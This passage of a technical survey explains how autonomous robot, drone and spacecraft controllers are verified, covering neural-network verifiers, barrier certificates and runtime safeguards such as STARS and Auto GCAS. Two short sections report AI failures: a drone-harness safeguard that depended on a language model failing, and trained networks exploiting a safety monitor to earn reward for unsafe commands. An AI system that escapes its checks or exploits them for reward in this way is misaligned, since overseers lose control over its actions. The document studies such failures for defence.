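*VASO* (2026) tested plans for a wheeled robot and a drone against rules in temporal logic. One rule required the robot to stop at the next step whenever it observed people. The researchers generated 400 plans, 40 for each skill. They checked all 400 against the general rules, but checked the rules specific to a skill only on that skill's 40 plans. Even if all 40 passed, the true rate of violations for that skill could be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. If all 400 passed a general rule, the limit would be about 0.7%. Tests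 of this size can compare planners, but each new plan would still need to be checked before a robot used it.

The rules used to check an agent's choices may be wrong, particularly if a language model writes them. In *As You Wish* (2026), one language model plans missions for farm robots and another writes the temporal-logic rules for checking those plans. If the rules don't match what the farmer meant, a plan can pass every check and still do the wrong thing.

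*Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2026) tests for mistranslations that make a mission impossible. The researchers asked three language models to translate a mission with a 30-minute limit, a school zone and a construction zone into signal temporal logic. Their checker calculated whether the vehicle could satisfy each part of the translation, and it stopped an impossible mission before it reached the planner. But it examines the parts separately, so it may miss conflicts between requirements. It would also pass a translation that is possible but wrong.

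Formal rules can also make a planner less effective. AutoTAMP, another system in the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite*, has a language model translate instructions into temporal logic for a separate motion planner. On a task with only soft time limits, it scored 82.5%, compared with 92.0% for a language model that planned the task directly.

A checker can protect a drone only if the language model cannot bypass it. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* reports tests in simulation and in netted cages. The safeguards outside the language model's control worked in every trial, while the one that depended on the model failed in at least one.

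## Can a controller that learned its behaviour be verified?

A trained controller is usually a neural network, which is a long calculation. A training program adjusted the constants in that calculation, called weights, until the results were good. Like a language model, the controller has no plans for a checker to inspect, but engineers can specify its behaviour more easily than a language model's. It typically receives a handful of measurements, such as distances and speeds, and returns a few commands, so engineers can write down which commands are acceptable for which measurements.

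*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) defines neural network verification using two conditions, P on the inputs and Q on the outputs. A verifier has to prove that every input satisfying P gives an output satisfying Q, or find a counterexample. For ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft how to avoid each other, P might be that another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, and Q that the advice is not "clear of conflict".

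For a network that classifies camera images, P usually describes a small region around one photograph, such as all images whose pixels each differ from it by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. Q requires the network to give every image in that region the same label. This property, called robustness, is weaker than correctness, because a network could label a pedestrian as a shadow in every one of those images. Engineers verify robustness instead of correctness because correct vision is hard to specify.

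### Why the problem is hard

A network consists of many small units. Each multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results and a constant to get a number z. In the most common design, it then outputs z if z is positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed set of active units (those with a positive z), the whole network reduces to a linear formula, which standard methods can check quickly. But n units have up to 2ⁿ patterns of activity. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which allows up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns.

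A large number of cases doesn't prove that a problem is hard, because there may be a shortcut. The evidence against a shortcut comes from translating logic puzzles into networks. Suppose a puzzle has several true-or-false variables and many rules of the form "x or y or z must be true". Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit max(0, 1 − x − y − z) outputs 1 if the rule is broken and 0 if it is satisfied, so adding one such unit per rule counts the broken rules. (Where a rule contains "not x", 1 − x replaces x.)

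A network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1, which have no meaning in the puzzle. They can be excluded by requiring a second total, the sum of x − max(0, 2x − 1) over all the variables, to be zero. Each term is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The puzzle therefore has a solution exactly when some input makes both totals zero.

A verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly. These puzzles are NP-complete, so a fast method for them would give a fast method for a huge range of other problems that seem to have none. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a translation of this kind to prove that verifying networks with such units is NP-complete too. The result concerns the worst case, so tools could still be fast on many practical networks.

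### Bounding and splitting

Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two units:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

The requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. Since y is the absolute value of x, its true maximum is 1.

The simplest form of bound propagation carries a lower and an upper limit through each operation. The first row of the table shows the result for the full range of x.

| Range of x | max(0, x) | max(0, −x) | y |
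|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

The limits in the first row are true but too loose to prove the requirement. An output of 2 would need both units to output 1 together, so x would have to be 1 and −1 at once. If the range is split at zero, one unit always outputs zero in each half, so y is at most 1. The two halves cover every input, which completes the proof.

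Branch-and-bound automates this procedure. The tool computes bounds and stops if they prove the requirement. Otherwise it tries some inputs in search of a real violation, which would disprove the requirement. If it finds none, it splits the problem and repeats the process on each part until it has proved every part or found a violation.

Splitting the inputs works well for ACAS Xu, which has only five, so halving the range of each gives 32 boxes. A small colour image has 3,072 inputs, and halving each range would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes. For images, tools therefore usually split on a unit, treating it as active in one branch and inactive in the other. They need to do this only for units whose bounds allow both states. After enough splits the network is linear in every branch, so the search must end, though it may take far too long.

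Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. The leading tools carry straight lines through the network instead of plain numbers. When x is between −1 and 1, max(0, x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

The x cancels, and the proof needs no splitting. Lines record that both units depend on the same input, which the plain limits did not. In deeper networks, each unit leaves a gap between the line and the true output. These gaps add up from layer to layer, so tools still have to split.

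Solver-based methods instead translate the network into constraints for a general-purpose program. For a unit with input z between −1 and 1 and output h, an engineer adds a variable d that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ d, h ≤ z + 1 − d

The inequalities force h to equal z if d is 1, and force h to be zero and z to be zero or negative if d is 0. The solver then looks for the largest possible y. If it temporarily lets d be a fraction, adding the last two inequalities gives h ≤ (z + 1)/2, which is the same line as before. The two approaches are therefore closely related, and several tools combine them. Exact solvers slow down on large networks because every undecided unit adds another yes-or-no variable.

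A third group of tools uses a technique from programs that solve logic puzzles. When such a tool finds that a combination of active units is impossible, it records this and never explores that combination again. In the example, it would record that the two units cannot both be active.

### What the tools can settle

Researchers compare their tools for verifying neural networks every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the results from July 2026. The main track contained 3,373 problems in 24 sets, up from 16 sets in the previous contest (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

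The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of the problems came from one set about classifying sentences, which it settled completely. It settled 91% of the rest.

| Problem set | Weights per network | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 80 of 80 |
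| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 images | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The VGGNet16 set is small, and some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change, so it is certain whether most units are active. Transformers, the type of network also used in language models, contain more kinds of curved function, which straight lines fit less well. The transformer set, like the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets, also excludes every image that a simpler method could verify. The tools had 100 seconds for each of these problems.

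A test without such filtering gives a better estimate of how often verification fails. It used six image classifiers that had been trained to be easy to verify, and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per classifier. The tool ran out of time on 5% of the 60,000 problems, and on 14% for the worst classifier. Training the classifiers to be easy to verify also made them less accurate. The most accurate of the six labelled 85% of the test images correctly, and the tool could prove robustness for only 60%. When each pixel could change by 8/255 instead of 2/255, which required training different classifiers, the tool could prove robustness for at most 35% of the images.

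The verifiers themselves contain mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools, including α,β-CROWN on one occasion, gave a wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample. ACT reported proofs of all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than any other tool. This may be a real advance, but the designers of the set had removed the images with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT also incurred ten penalties on other sets. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

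Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months using Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, came second and settled 3,108 problems without a penalty. Its success makes independent proof checking more urgent, because verifiers are becoming quick to write and may contain code that nobody has read closely.

### Why one step is not enough

A network can meet a sensible requirement at every step and still cause a crash. Suppose a verifier proves that a drone's network always commands full braking when the drone is within 5 metres of a wall. A drone that approaches at 10 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop, so it still hits the wall. The proof covers what the network commands, but not how the drone moves in response.

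Reachability analysis checks the closed loop by following all possible runs together. It begins with the set of possible starting states and computes a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe region, the system is safe for the steps computed. An overlap is inconclusive, because the computed sets normally include states the system cannot reach.

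The excess can grow quickly. Suppose a robot's position x is between −1 and 1, and its controller commands a move of −x/2, so the distance from zero halves at each step. A tool that bounds the position and the command separately adds a range of −1 to 1 to a range of −0.5 to 0.5, and gets a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the new position. After ten steps the robot is within 0.001 of zero, but the computed range is about −58 to 58. A tool that records how the command depends on x computes the correct range.

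The shape of the sets also affects accuracy. If a system rotates a square of possible states by 45 degrees per step, and a tool encloses the result in an upright square each time, the sides grow by a factor of √2 per step. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the computed square is 16 times as wide. More flexible shapes reduce this error but require more computation.

### Branch-and-bound for the whole loop

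*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) extended branch-and-bound from single networks to closed loops. Its tool, CLIPPER, links a copy of the controller and the equations of motion for each time step into one long calculation. It bounds curved terms in the equations between flat surfaces, much as other tools bound a unit between lines. If the bounds are too loose, it can split the range of a state variable at any step, including intermediate ones. CLIPPER starts with a fast method that encloses the possible states in a new box at each step. Where this fails, it relates later states directly to the starting state.

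CLIPPER was tested on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for neural controllers. In four of them the requirement was false, so there was nothing to prove, and CLIPPER only computed the reachable sets. The table lists the other eight.

| System | State variables | Units in the controller's hidden layers | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 5 layers of 20 | 50 | Proved in 0.5 s |
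| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 3 layers of 100 | 20 | Proved in 0.7 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 layers of 64 | 30 | Proved in 3.5 s |
| Car driving to a target | 4 | 1 layer of 500 | 50 | Proved in 79 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 30 | Proved in 106 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 30 | Proved in 865 s |
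| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 50 | Inconclusive |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 | Inconclusive |

CLIPPER was tested against five other tools and solved every problem that any of them did. An older solver-based tool took four and a half hours to verify the car driving to a target. But a tool called CORA was faster than CLIPPER on that problem and on both obstacle problems, probably because these systems rotate the set of states and CORA uses shapes more flexible than boxes.

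The two obstacle-avoiding robots differ only in how their controllers were trained, but the controller trained to resist disturbances took an eighth as long to verify as the other. Designers can therefore make a controller easier to verify through the way they train it.

Most of the looseness came from the equations of motion, not the networks. In the controller with 500 units, only seven could switch between active and inactive across the states the car might reach, and CLIPPER did not need to split on a unit in any of the 12 problems. The proofs are about versions of the systems that move in discrete steps of 0.05 to 1 second, so they do not cover what happens between steps.

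Controllers that use a camera are much harder to verify. Akinwande and colleagues also studied an emergency braking system in which a second network generates the camera images from the distance to an obstacle. Earlier researchers had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and could not decide 3,868 of them. CLIPPER decided 1,116 of these, but 1,105 needed only a simple calculation of stopping distance that ignored what the network would do. Analysing the network decided only 11 more, and 2,752 are still undecided.

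### A function that keeps falling

Certificates, such as v² − 2bd for the braking drone, avoid following runs step by step. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, use a function V that proves both that a system reaches its goal and that it avoids unsafe states on the way. V assigns a number to each state and must meet four conditions:

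- V is at most b on every starting state.
- From any state outside the goal where V is at most b, V falls by at least e in the next step, where e is a fixed positive number.
- V is at least a on every unsafe state, where a is greater than b.
- V never falls below some number m.

V starts at or below b and falls at every step until the system reaches the goal, so V never exceeds b on the way. Every unsafe state has V of at least a, which is greater than b, so the system cannot enter one before it reaches the goal.

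The system must also reach the goal. If it has not done so before step n, V has fallen n times, by at least e each time, and is at most b − ne. Since V cannot be less than m, n can be at most (b − m)/e, so the system reaches the goal within that many steps. V must fall by at least a fixed amount each time, because falls of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on could continue for ever without adding up to more than 1.

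Suppose a robot starts within 10 metres of a charging point, and its controller removes a fifth of the remaining distance at each step. Let V be the distance, which the two-unit network from earlier computes exactly if the robot moves along a line. The goal is to be within 1 metre, and anything beyond 12 metres is unsafe. Then b is 10, a is 12 and m is 0. Outside the goal the distance exceeds 1 metre, so it falls by more than 0.2 metres per step, and e can be 0.2. The certificate guarantees arrival within 50 steps. The robot needs at most 11, because it moves further per step when it is far away.

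The conditions refer to only one step at a time. However long the run, a verifier therefore needs one copy of the controller and two of V, one for the state before the step and one for the state after. Following 50 steps directly would need 50 copies of the controller.

### Training, checking and retraining

Engineers can rarely guess a suitable V for a complicated system, so Mandal and colleagues train a second neural network to serve as V. They train V and the controller together on a sample of states, with a penalty wherever a condition fails, until the penalty is zero. The conditions then hold on the sample but may fail elsewhere, so a verifier searches all the states in the region of interest. If it finds a counterexample, the training program adds several nearby states to the sample and trains again. Without the nearby states, a network might learn to handle only the counterexample.

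When the verifier finds no more counterexamples, the conditions hold everywhere and the proof is complete. The proof applies to the final controller, which may differ from the original because it was retrained too. The loop may never finish. Mandal and colleagues stopped each attempt after 12 hours, and when one failed, they could not tell whether the controller was unsafe or the training had merely missed a suitable V.

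Two changes made success more likely. The first sets V before training to be high on unsafe states and low in the goal, so training only has to handle the states in between. The second divides a large task among several controllers, each with its own certificate. Each controller brings the system into the region where the next one's certificate applies, until the last controller brings it to the goal. With these methods, the researchers verified a controller with two layers of 20 units for a simulated spacecraft docking task.

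The step bound can be too loose to be useful. Mandal and colleagues set b to 1 and e to 10⁻⁷. If V never fell below −10, for example, the proof would allow up to 110 million steps. An operator with limited fuel or time would need a larger e or a separate proof that the controller meets a deadline.

The 2026 competition included certificate problems. α,β-CROWN and two other tools settled all 12 problems in one set, which had two to six state variables, and found that half of the certificates were faulty. On the quadrotor set in the earlier table, only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved anything. That set replaced the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate the aircraft, so the proofs hold for the real aircraft only as far as the network is accurate.

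Other certificates can cover larger networks if they prove less. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions whose size depends on the width of a network's last two layers but not on how many layers it has. These conditions can show that any two runs under the same disturbances grow closer together. The method requires the rest of the system to be mostly linear, and it does not show that either run avoids a particular obstacle.

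### Several learned agents

When several agents controlled by neural networks share a space, engineers must analyse all the networks together unless they can assume how the other agents will behave. Each added agent brings more variables. It also increases the error in the analysis, because a loose bound on one drone's position loosens the bounds on its neighbours' responses.

Memory adds more variables. Some networks carry numbers forward from one step to the next, for example to estimate an object's speed from successive distances. Two drones that return to the same positions may then act differently because their memories have changed, so a verifier has to treat the memory as part of the state. Three agents with four physical variables and 16 memory values each have 60 variables in total. Halving the range of every variable once would give about 10¹⁸ boxes.

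In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025), Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti verify groups of neural agents with memory against requirements in temporal logic. If a requirement has a time limit, a verifier can join one copy of the networks for each time step and then use bound propagation, splitting and solvers, as for a single agent. On time-limited requirements, their method was about ten times faster than earlier ones in standard simulated environments for one or several agents.

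The method also handles requirements without a time limit, which no number of copies would be enough to check. To disprove one, it looks for a loop, like the delivery drone's endless wait for clearance. Both the agents' positions and their memories have to return to their earlier values, or the next lap might be different. To prove that the agents never enter an unsafe state, the method looks for a set of safe states that contains all the starting states and that no step can leave. If it finds neither a loop nor such a set, the requirement is neither proved nor disproved.

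A joint proof of this kind covers only one particular group of agents. Methods for verifying swarms of any size do not apply, because these networks work with continuous measurements and may differ from one another. If engineers retrain one agent, they have to repeat the proof, because it showed only that the others were safe alongside the old version.

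## Can a system be kept safe if its controller cannot be verified?

Runtime assurance leaves a neural network unverified but sends each of its commands through a small verified component. This component passes on safe commands and alters or replaces unsafe ones.

Run time assurance works with any controller, including a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

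### When to intervene

A car moving at 100 miles per hour toward a wall two feet away has not hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent a crash. Runtime assurance therefore has to keep the system in a safe set, which contains only states from which some sequence of available commands can avoid an accident forever.

As before, a vehicle that closes on an obstacle at 10 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop. But a monitor that acts every 0.1 seconds cannot wait until the distance is 10 metres, because the vehicle keeps moving between checks. If the controller may accelerate at 2 m/s² in the meantime, the calculation is:

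- Distance covered before the next check: 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 m
- Speed at the next check: 10 + 2 × 0.1 = 10.2 m/s
- Distance needed to stop from that speed: 10.2²/(2 × 5) = 10.40 m
- Total: 11.41 m

The monitor must intervene at about 11.4 metres. For speed v, braking b, permitted acceleration a and time T between checks, it can let the controller continue only if the distance d satisfies

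d ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/2b

The monitor must check whether the vehicle could still stop after one more interval of the worst permitted command. Less frequent checks therefore require a much larger margin. With one check per second, the monitor would have to intervene at 25.4 metres. A monitor that reads each command before it takes effect can use a smaller margin. If the command is only to coast for the next 0.1 seconds, 11 metres is enough.

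### Switching to a backup

In the switching design, also called the Simplex architecture, the monitor predicts the next state under the controller's command. If that state is in the safe set, the command goes through. If not, a backup controller takes over. Engineers have already proved that the backup keeps the system in the safe set.

The safety proof assumes that the system starts in the safe set. At each step, either the monitor has checked that the command leads to another safe state, or the backup keeps the system safe. The system therefore never leaves the set, as long as the model is accurate. The proof does not depend on how the main controller works, so engineers can retrain or replace the controller without repeating the proof.

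For simple systems, engineers can calculate the safe set in advance, as in the braking example. For more complicated ones, the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre at every step to check that it causes no accident and ends in a condition the system can maintain, such as a drone on the ground, an aeroplane circling or a spacecraft in a safe orbit. Auto GCAS uses this kind of simulation. Longer predictions need less preparation but are more sensitive to noise.

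Simulation also lets the system use an unverified backup. If the backup fails to find a new safe manoeuvre, the system follows the last one that passed the check.

If the monitor returns control as soon as the danger passes, the system may switch rapidly between the two controllers and wear out its motors. Designers can prevent this by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition holds. Auto GCAS, for example, continues its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a path clear of the ground.

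### Making the smallest change

The filtering design picks the command closest to the controller's request from those that would keep the system in its safe set. It usually relies on a control barrier function, h, which assigns each state a number that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it.

The condition on h is that, in every safe state, some available command keeps h from falling faster than a certain limit. The limit shrinks as h approaches zero, and at zero h may not fall at all. If the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, the condition is:

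for every x with h(x) ≥ 0, some available u satisfies ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate of change of h. The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. If α(h) = kh for a positive constant k, then h can shrink no faster than e^(−kt), so it never becomes negative.

For the vehicle, a suitable function is h = 2bd − v², which is the earlier braking certificate with its sign reversed. If u is the commanded acceleration, h changes at the rate −2v(b + u), and the condition becomes

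u ≤ kh/2v − b

The table gives the highest acceleration allowed at 10 m/s, with b = 5 m/s² and k = 1 per second.

| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 200 | 5 m/s² |
| 24 m | 140 | 2 m/s² |
| 20 m | 100 | 0 |
| 15 m | 50 | −2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

If the controller requests 2 m/s², the filter passes the command unchanged until the vehicle is 24 metres away, then reduces it gradually. With k = 5, it would not intervene until 12.8 metres and would then brake more sharply. Full braking satisfies the condition everywhere in the safe set, so the filter always has a permitted command available. The formula assumes continuous adjustment, so a filter that updates every 0.1 seconds needs some extra margin.

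*Control Barrier Functions* (2019) lists uses in cars, quadrotors, walking robots and groups of robots. One group is at the Robotarium, a laboratory whose robots anyone can program over the internet. Its staff could not realistically verify every program users submit, so a filter prevents the robots from colliding, no matter what the program commands.

### The STARS programme

The US Air Force programme STARS, in which simulated satellites learned to inspect another spacecraft, combined both designs. As Hobbs and colleagues describe it, a neural network on each satellite issues commands to thrust or rotate, and a runtime assurance component checks them. A supervisor on the ground chooses which trained network to use, sets the safety limits and can override the network with scripted commands.

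Many spacecraft already have a crude safeguard called safe mode. After a fault, it charges the batteries and tries to contact the ground, which interrupts the mission. The STARS team wanted smaller corrections that would let the satellite keep working. They describe 11 constraints.

| Subject | What the inspecting satellite must do |
|---|---|
| Separation | Avoid hitting the inspected spacecraft or another inspector |
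| Approach speed | Slow down as it gets closer |
| Range | Stay within a maximum distance |
| Loss of thrust | Stay on a path that would not cause a collision if the thrusters failed |
| Velocity | Stay below a maximum speed along each axis |
| Rotation | Stay below a maximum turning rate |
| Sun exposure | Keep sensitive sensors pointed away from the Sun |
| Communication | Keep an orientation that allows contact with a ground station |
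| Temperature | Keep every component from getting too hot or too cold |
| Battery | Keep an orientation that generates enough power |
| Fuel | Stay within a total fuel limit |

A filter can enforce several constraints at once, with a barrier function for each. A switch handles the constraints that the team could not express this way, such as the fuel limit. The team also developed a safeguard that steers a satellite into an elliptical path around the inspected spacecraft, where it can wait without using fuel or risking a collision.

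The team tested the networks and safeguards in a laboratory on small drones that imitated satellites. The drones stayed within the constraints and continued their task despite disturbances. On processors suitable for spacecraft, the networks and most versions of the filter took less than 2 milliseconds per command, fast enough to issue ten commands a second. The filter ran faster when the network's commands were already safe.

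STARS did not include a test in orbit. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a later project that took a learned attitude controller from simulation to orbit. The framework adds a "watchdog" that monitors activity inside the network for signs of worsening performance, while a separate safeguard enforces the hard limits.

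### Networks that depend on the safeguard

Training a network with the safeguard switched on can teach it to issue unsafe commands. Suppose the network commands a satellite to approach too fast and the safeguard slows the satellite down. The satellite docks, and the training program rewards the network for a command that would have caused a crash. The network may therefore never learn to slow the satellite without the safeguard.

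For *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 networks. In the docking tasks, a simulated satellite started 100 to 150 metres from its target. Some training runs included a small penalty each time the safeguard intervened. The table gives average success rates for one training method and one type of switching safeguard. Each row covers ten networks, each tested 100 times.

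| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with safeguard on | Success with safeguard off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The STARS team concluded that networks come to depend on the safeguard unless the reward discourages it. The table suggests a more cautious conclusion, because the penalty only narrowed the gap in two dimensions, and networks trained in the same way differed in whether they became dependent. The most reliable approach across all the experiments was to train without a safeguard and penalise violations directly, but this is practical only in a simulator, where crashes do no damage.

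A safeguard can also help training. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), removing the safeguard and its penalty roughly tripled a measure of how far a simulated quadrotor strayed from its target state.

A network's dependence on the safeguard matters even if engineers intend the safeguard to run all the time, because the STARS interface lets the supervisor switch individual constraints off. If that happened, a network that had learned to slow down would still have some protection, while one that relied on the safeguard might crash.

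### Checking rules on live data

Barrier functions work well for distances and speeds, but some rules concern the order of events. A monitor can check these if engineers write them in a temporal logic that refers only to the past. For example, a delivery drone might have to satisfy

always (touches down → (no person detected since site clear))

The part in brackets means that the camera has reported the site clear at some point and has not detected a person since. The monitor can check this by storing one bit instead of the whole flight. At each step, "p since q" is true if q is true now, or if p is true now and "p since q" was true at the previous step. The monitor can therefore always determine whether the formula is true at the current step. The STARS team used past-time temporal logic to specify and verify an early version of its safeguard.

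A monitor of this kind can keep a system safe only if it acts before a rule is broken. The drone's monitor has to check the rule before the motors receive the command to touch down. In the braking vehicle, a monitor checking a rule such as "never hit the obstacle" would detect the problem too late, so the rule has to refer to the 11.4-metre limit.

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) enforces a safety rule on a wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. Unverified software handles navigation, while a separate BDI program reads the distance measurements and must stop the robot immediately if an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. The researchers translated this rule into temporal logic with FRET and used AJPF to verify that the program obeys it.

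The verification does not cover sensor data processing or message delivery between programs, and it does not show that the robot stops in time. A robot that brakes at 2 m/s², for example, can stop within 5 centimetres only if it is moving at less than about 0.45 m/s, even if it reacts instantly.

### Checking learned certificates during operation

Engineers can also use runtime checks when they have a learned certificate but cannot verify it everywhere in advance. These checks cover only the states the system visits, which are a tiny part of those possible. With 100 grid points for each of six variables, a full check would cover a trillion points, but checking a single path might take only about a hundred.

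*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) applies this idea to a simulated satellite approaching another. At each step, a monitor calculates a region containing every state the satellite could reach within a set time, using only the limits on its thrust. If the region contains no unsafe states, the satellite can continue. Otherwise, the monitor finds the nearby boundary of the certificate's safe set, checks the barrier condition there, and triggers a backup if the condition fails. The certificate is a neural network, which the monitor can check quickly by taking one set of active units at a time.

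After two hours, a standard verifier had not finished checking one certificate with eight layers of 16 units. The monitor found violations in 5 of 323 simulated runs when it checked 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 when it checked 20 seconds ahead. A warning does not mean the satellite would have crashed, because the region the monitor checks includes states the satellite might never have reached.

The monitor took less than 16 of the available 100 milliseconds per step on average across all the networks tested. However, the guarantee requires every check to finish on time, and an average cannot show that. Each check must also look far enough ahead to cover the time until the next result is ready, for the same reason that the braking monitor must act before 10 metres. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the backup may not react in time if the satellite is already close to leaving the safe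 set.

### What can still go wrong

Runtime assurance needs a state from which the system can recover. A drone can often hover or land, but an insulin pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, so its monitor has to intervene before the dose.

The safeguard also needs reliable sensors and an accurate model. Lu and colleagues note that the guarantee depends on the monitor, the backup, how well the system estimates its state and how often it takes measurements. If a wet road reduced braking from 5 to 4 m/s², a vehicle that began to brake 11.4 metres from the obstacle would hit it at about 3 m/s. Designers can plan for the weakest likely braking, which would move the intervention point to 14 metres. More generally, they can require the barrier condition to hold for every disturbance within stated limits. If the condition leaves out disturbances, a weaker guarantee may still be possible.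 *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within an enlarged version of the safe set, so designers must leave a margin between the original set and the real danger.

Constraints can conflict. For example, a satellite whose solar panels and sensitive sensor face the same way may be unable to charge its battery without pointing the sensor at the Sun. According to *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025), most theoretical results cover only one constraint. The paper proves that upper and lower limits on several quantities are compatible if the controller can influence each quantity independently. But the proof does not account for limits on the strength of the commands, which are the whole difficulty in the braking example.

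Some constraints rarely conflict. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), two constraints can conflict only when an obstacle is above the quadrotor and exactly in line with its thrust. A suitable command gets the quadrotor out of this position immediately, but until then the filter has to relax one constraint. *Feasibility Evaluation of Quadratic Programs for Constrained Control* (2025) offers a fast way to detect conflicts and select compatible constraints. Someone still has to decide which constraints the system may break, and in STARS the supervisor ranks them.

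A safe system may also fail to finish its task. Suppose a robot's controller always steers straight towards a charging point, but a long wall stands in the way. The filter removes only the part of each command that would take the robot into the wall, so the robot slides along the wall until it is directly opposite the charging point. It stops there, and returns to the same spot if someone pushes it sideways. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) studies this problem.

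Unnecessary interventions also cause trouble. The designers of Auto GCAS put avoiding harm and interference ahead of preventing collisions. One pilot warned that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. So the designers measured when pilots felt they had to pull up, and set the system to act later than an alert pilot would. They also had to make sure that a faulty navigation sensor could not cause the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

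### Runtime assurance or proof in advance?

Verifying a controller in advance can establish more than a safeguard can. A certificate like the one for the docking controller can guarantee that a satellite reaches its target, while a safeguard can enforce a speed limit on the way but cannot make the satellite dock. Verification can also reveal, before launch, a bad controller that a safeguard might otherwise have to correct throughout the mission.

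For large networks, runtime assurance is much easier than verifying the controller itself, because the safety proof gets harder as the physical system becomes more complicated, not as the network grows. Engineers still have to find a safe set, and methods for computing one in advance often fail on systems with many variables or produce sets so small that the safeguard intervenes too often. Both approaches also depend on an accurate model of how the system moves.

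Engineers can verify what they can about the network and use a safeguard for the rest. But a safeguard adds cost and components that can fail or come under attack. In their 2021 tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise against using one if a simple controller could do the job or if engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively.

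## What has been verified in spacecraft?

As early as 1997, NASA engineers exhaustively checked part of Remote Agent, the autonomous software that controlled the experimental probe Deep Space 1 during one week in May 1999. The software deadlocked in flight because of an error in a part that nobody had model-checked.

### Remote Agent

Remote Agent had three components. A planner turned goals into sequences of tasks, an executive carried them out by commanding the spacecraft's systems, and a third component diagnosed faults and suggested repairs. A team at NASA's Ames Research Center checked the core of the executive in April and May 1997 with a model checker called SPIN, as Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*.

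The executive ran many tasks at once, and they could conflict if, for example, one tried to turn a camera on while another tried to turn it off. To prevent this, each task had to lock a condition such as "camera on" before bringing it about. A background program, called a daemon, stayed idle until something changed, then compared the locked conditions with the actual state of the spacecraft.

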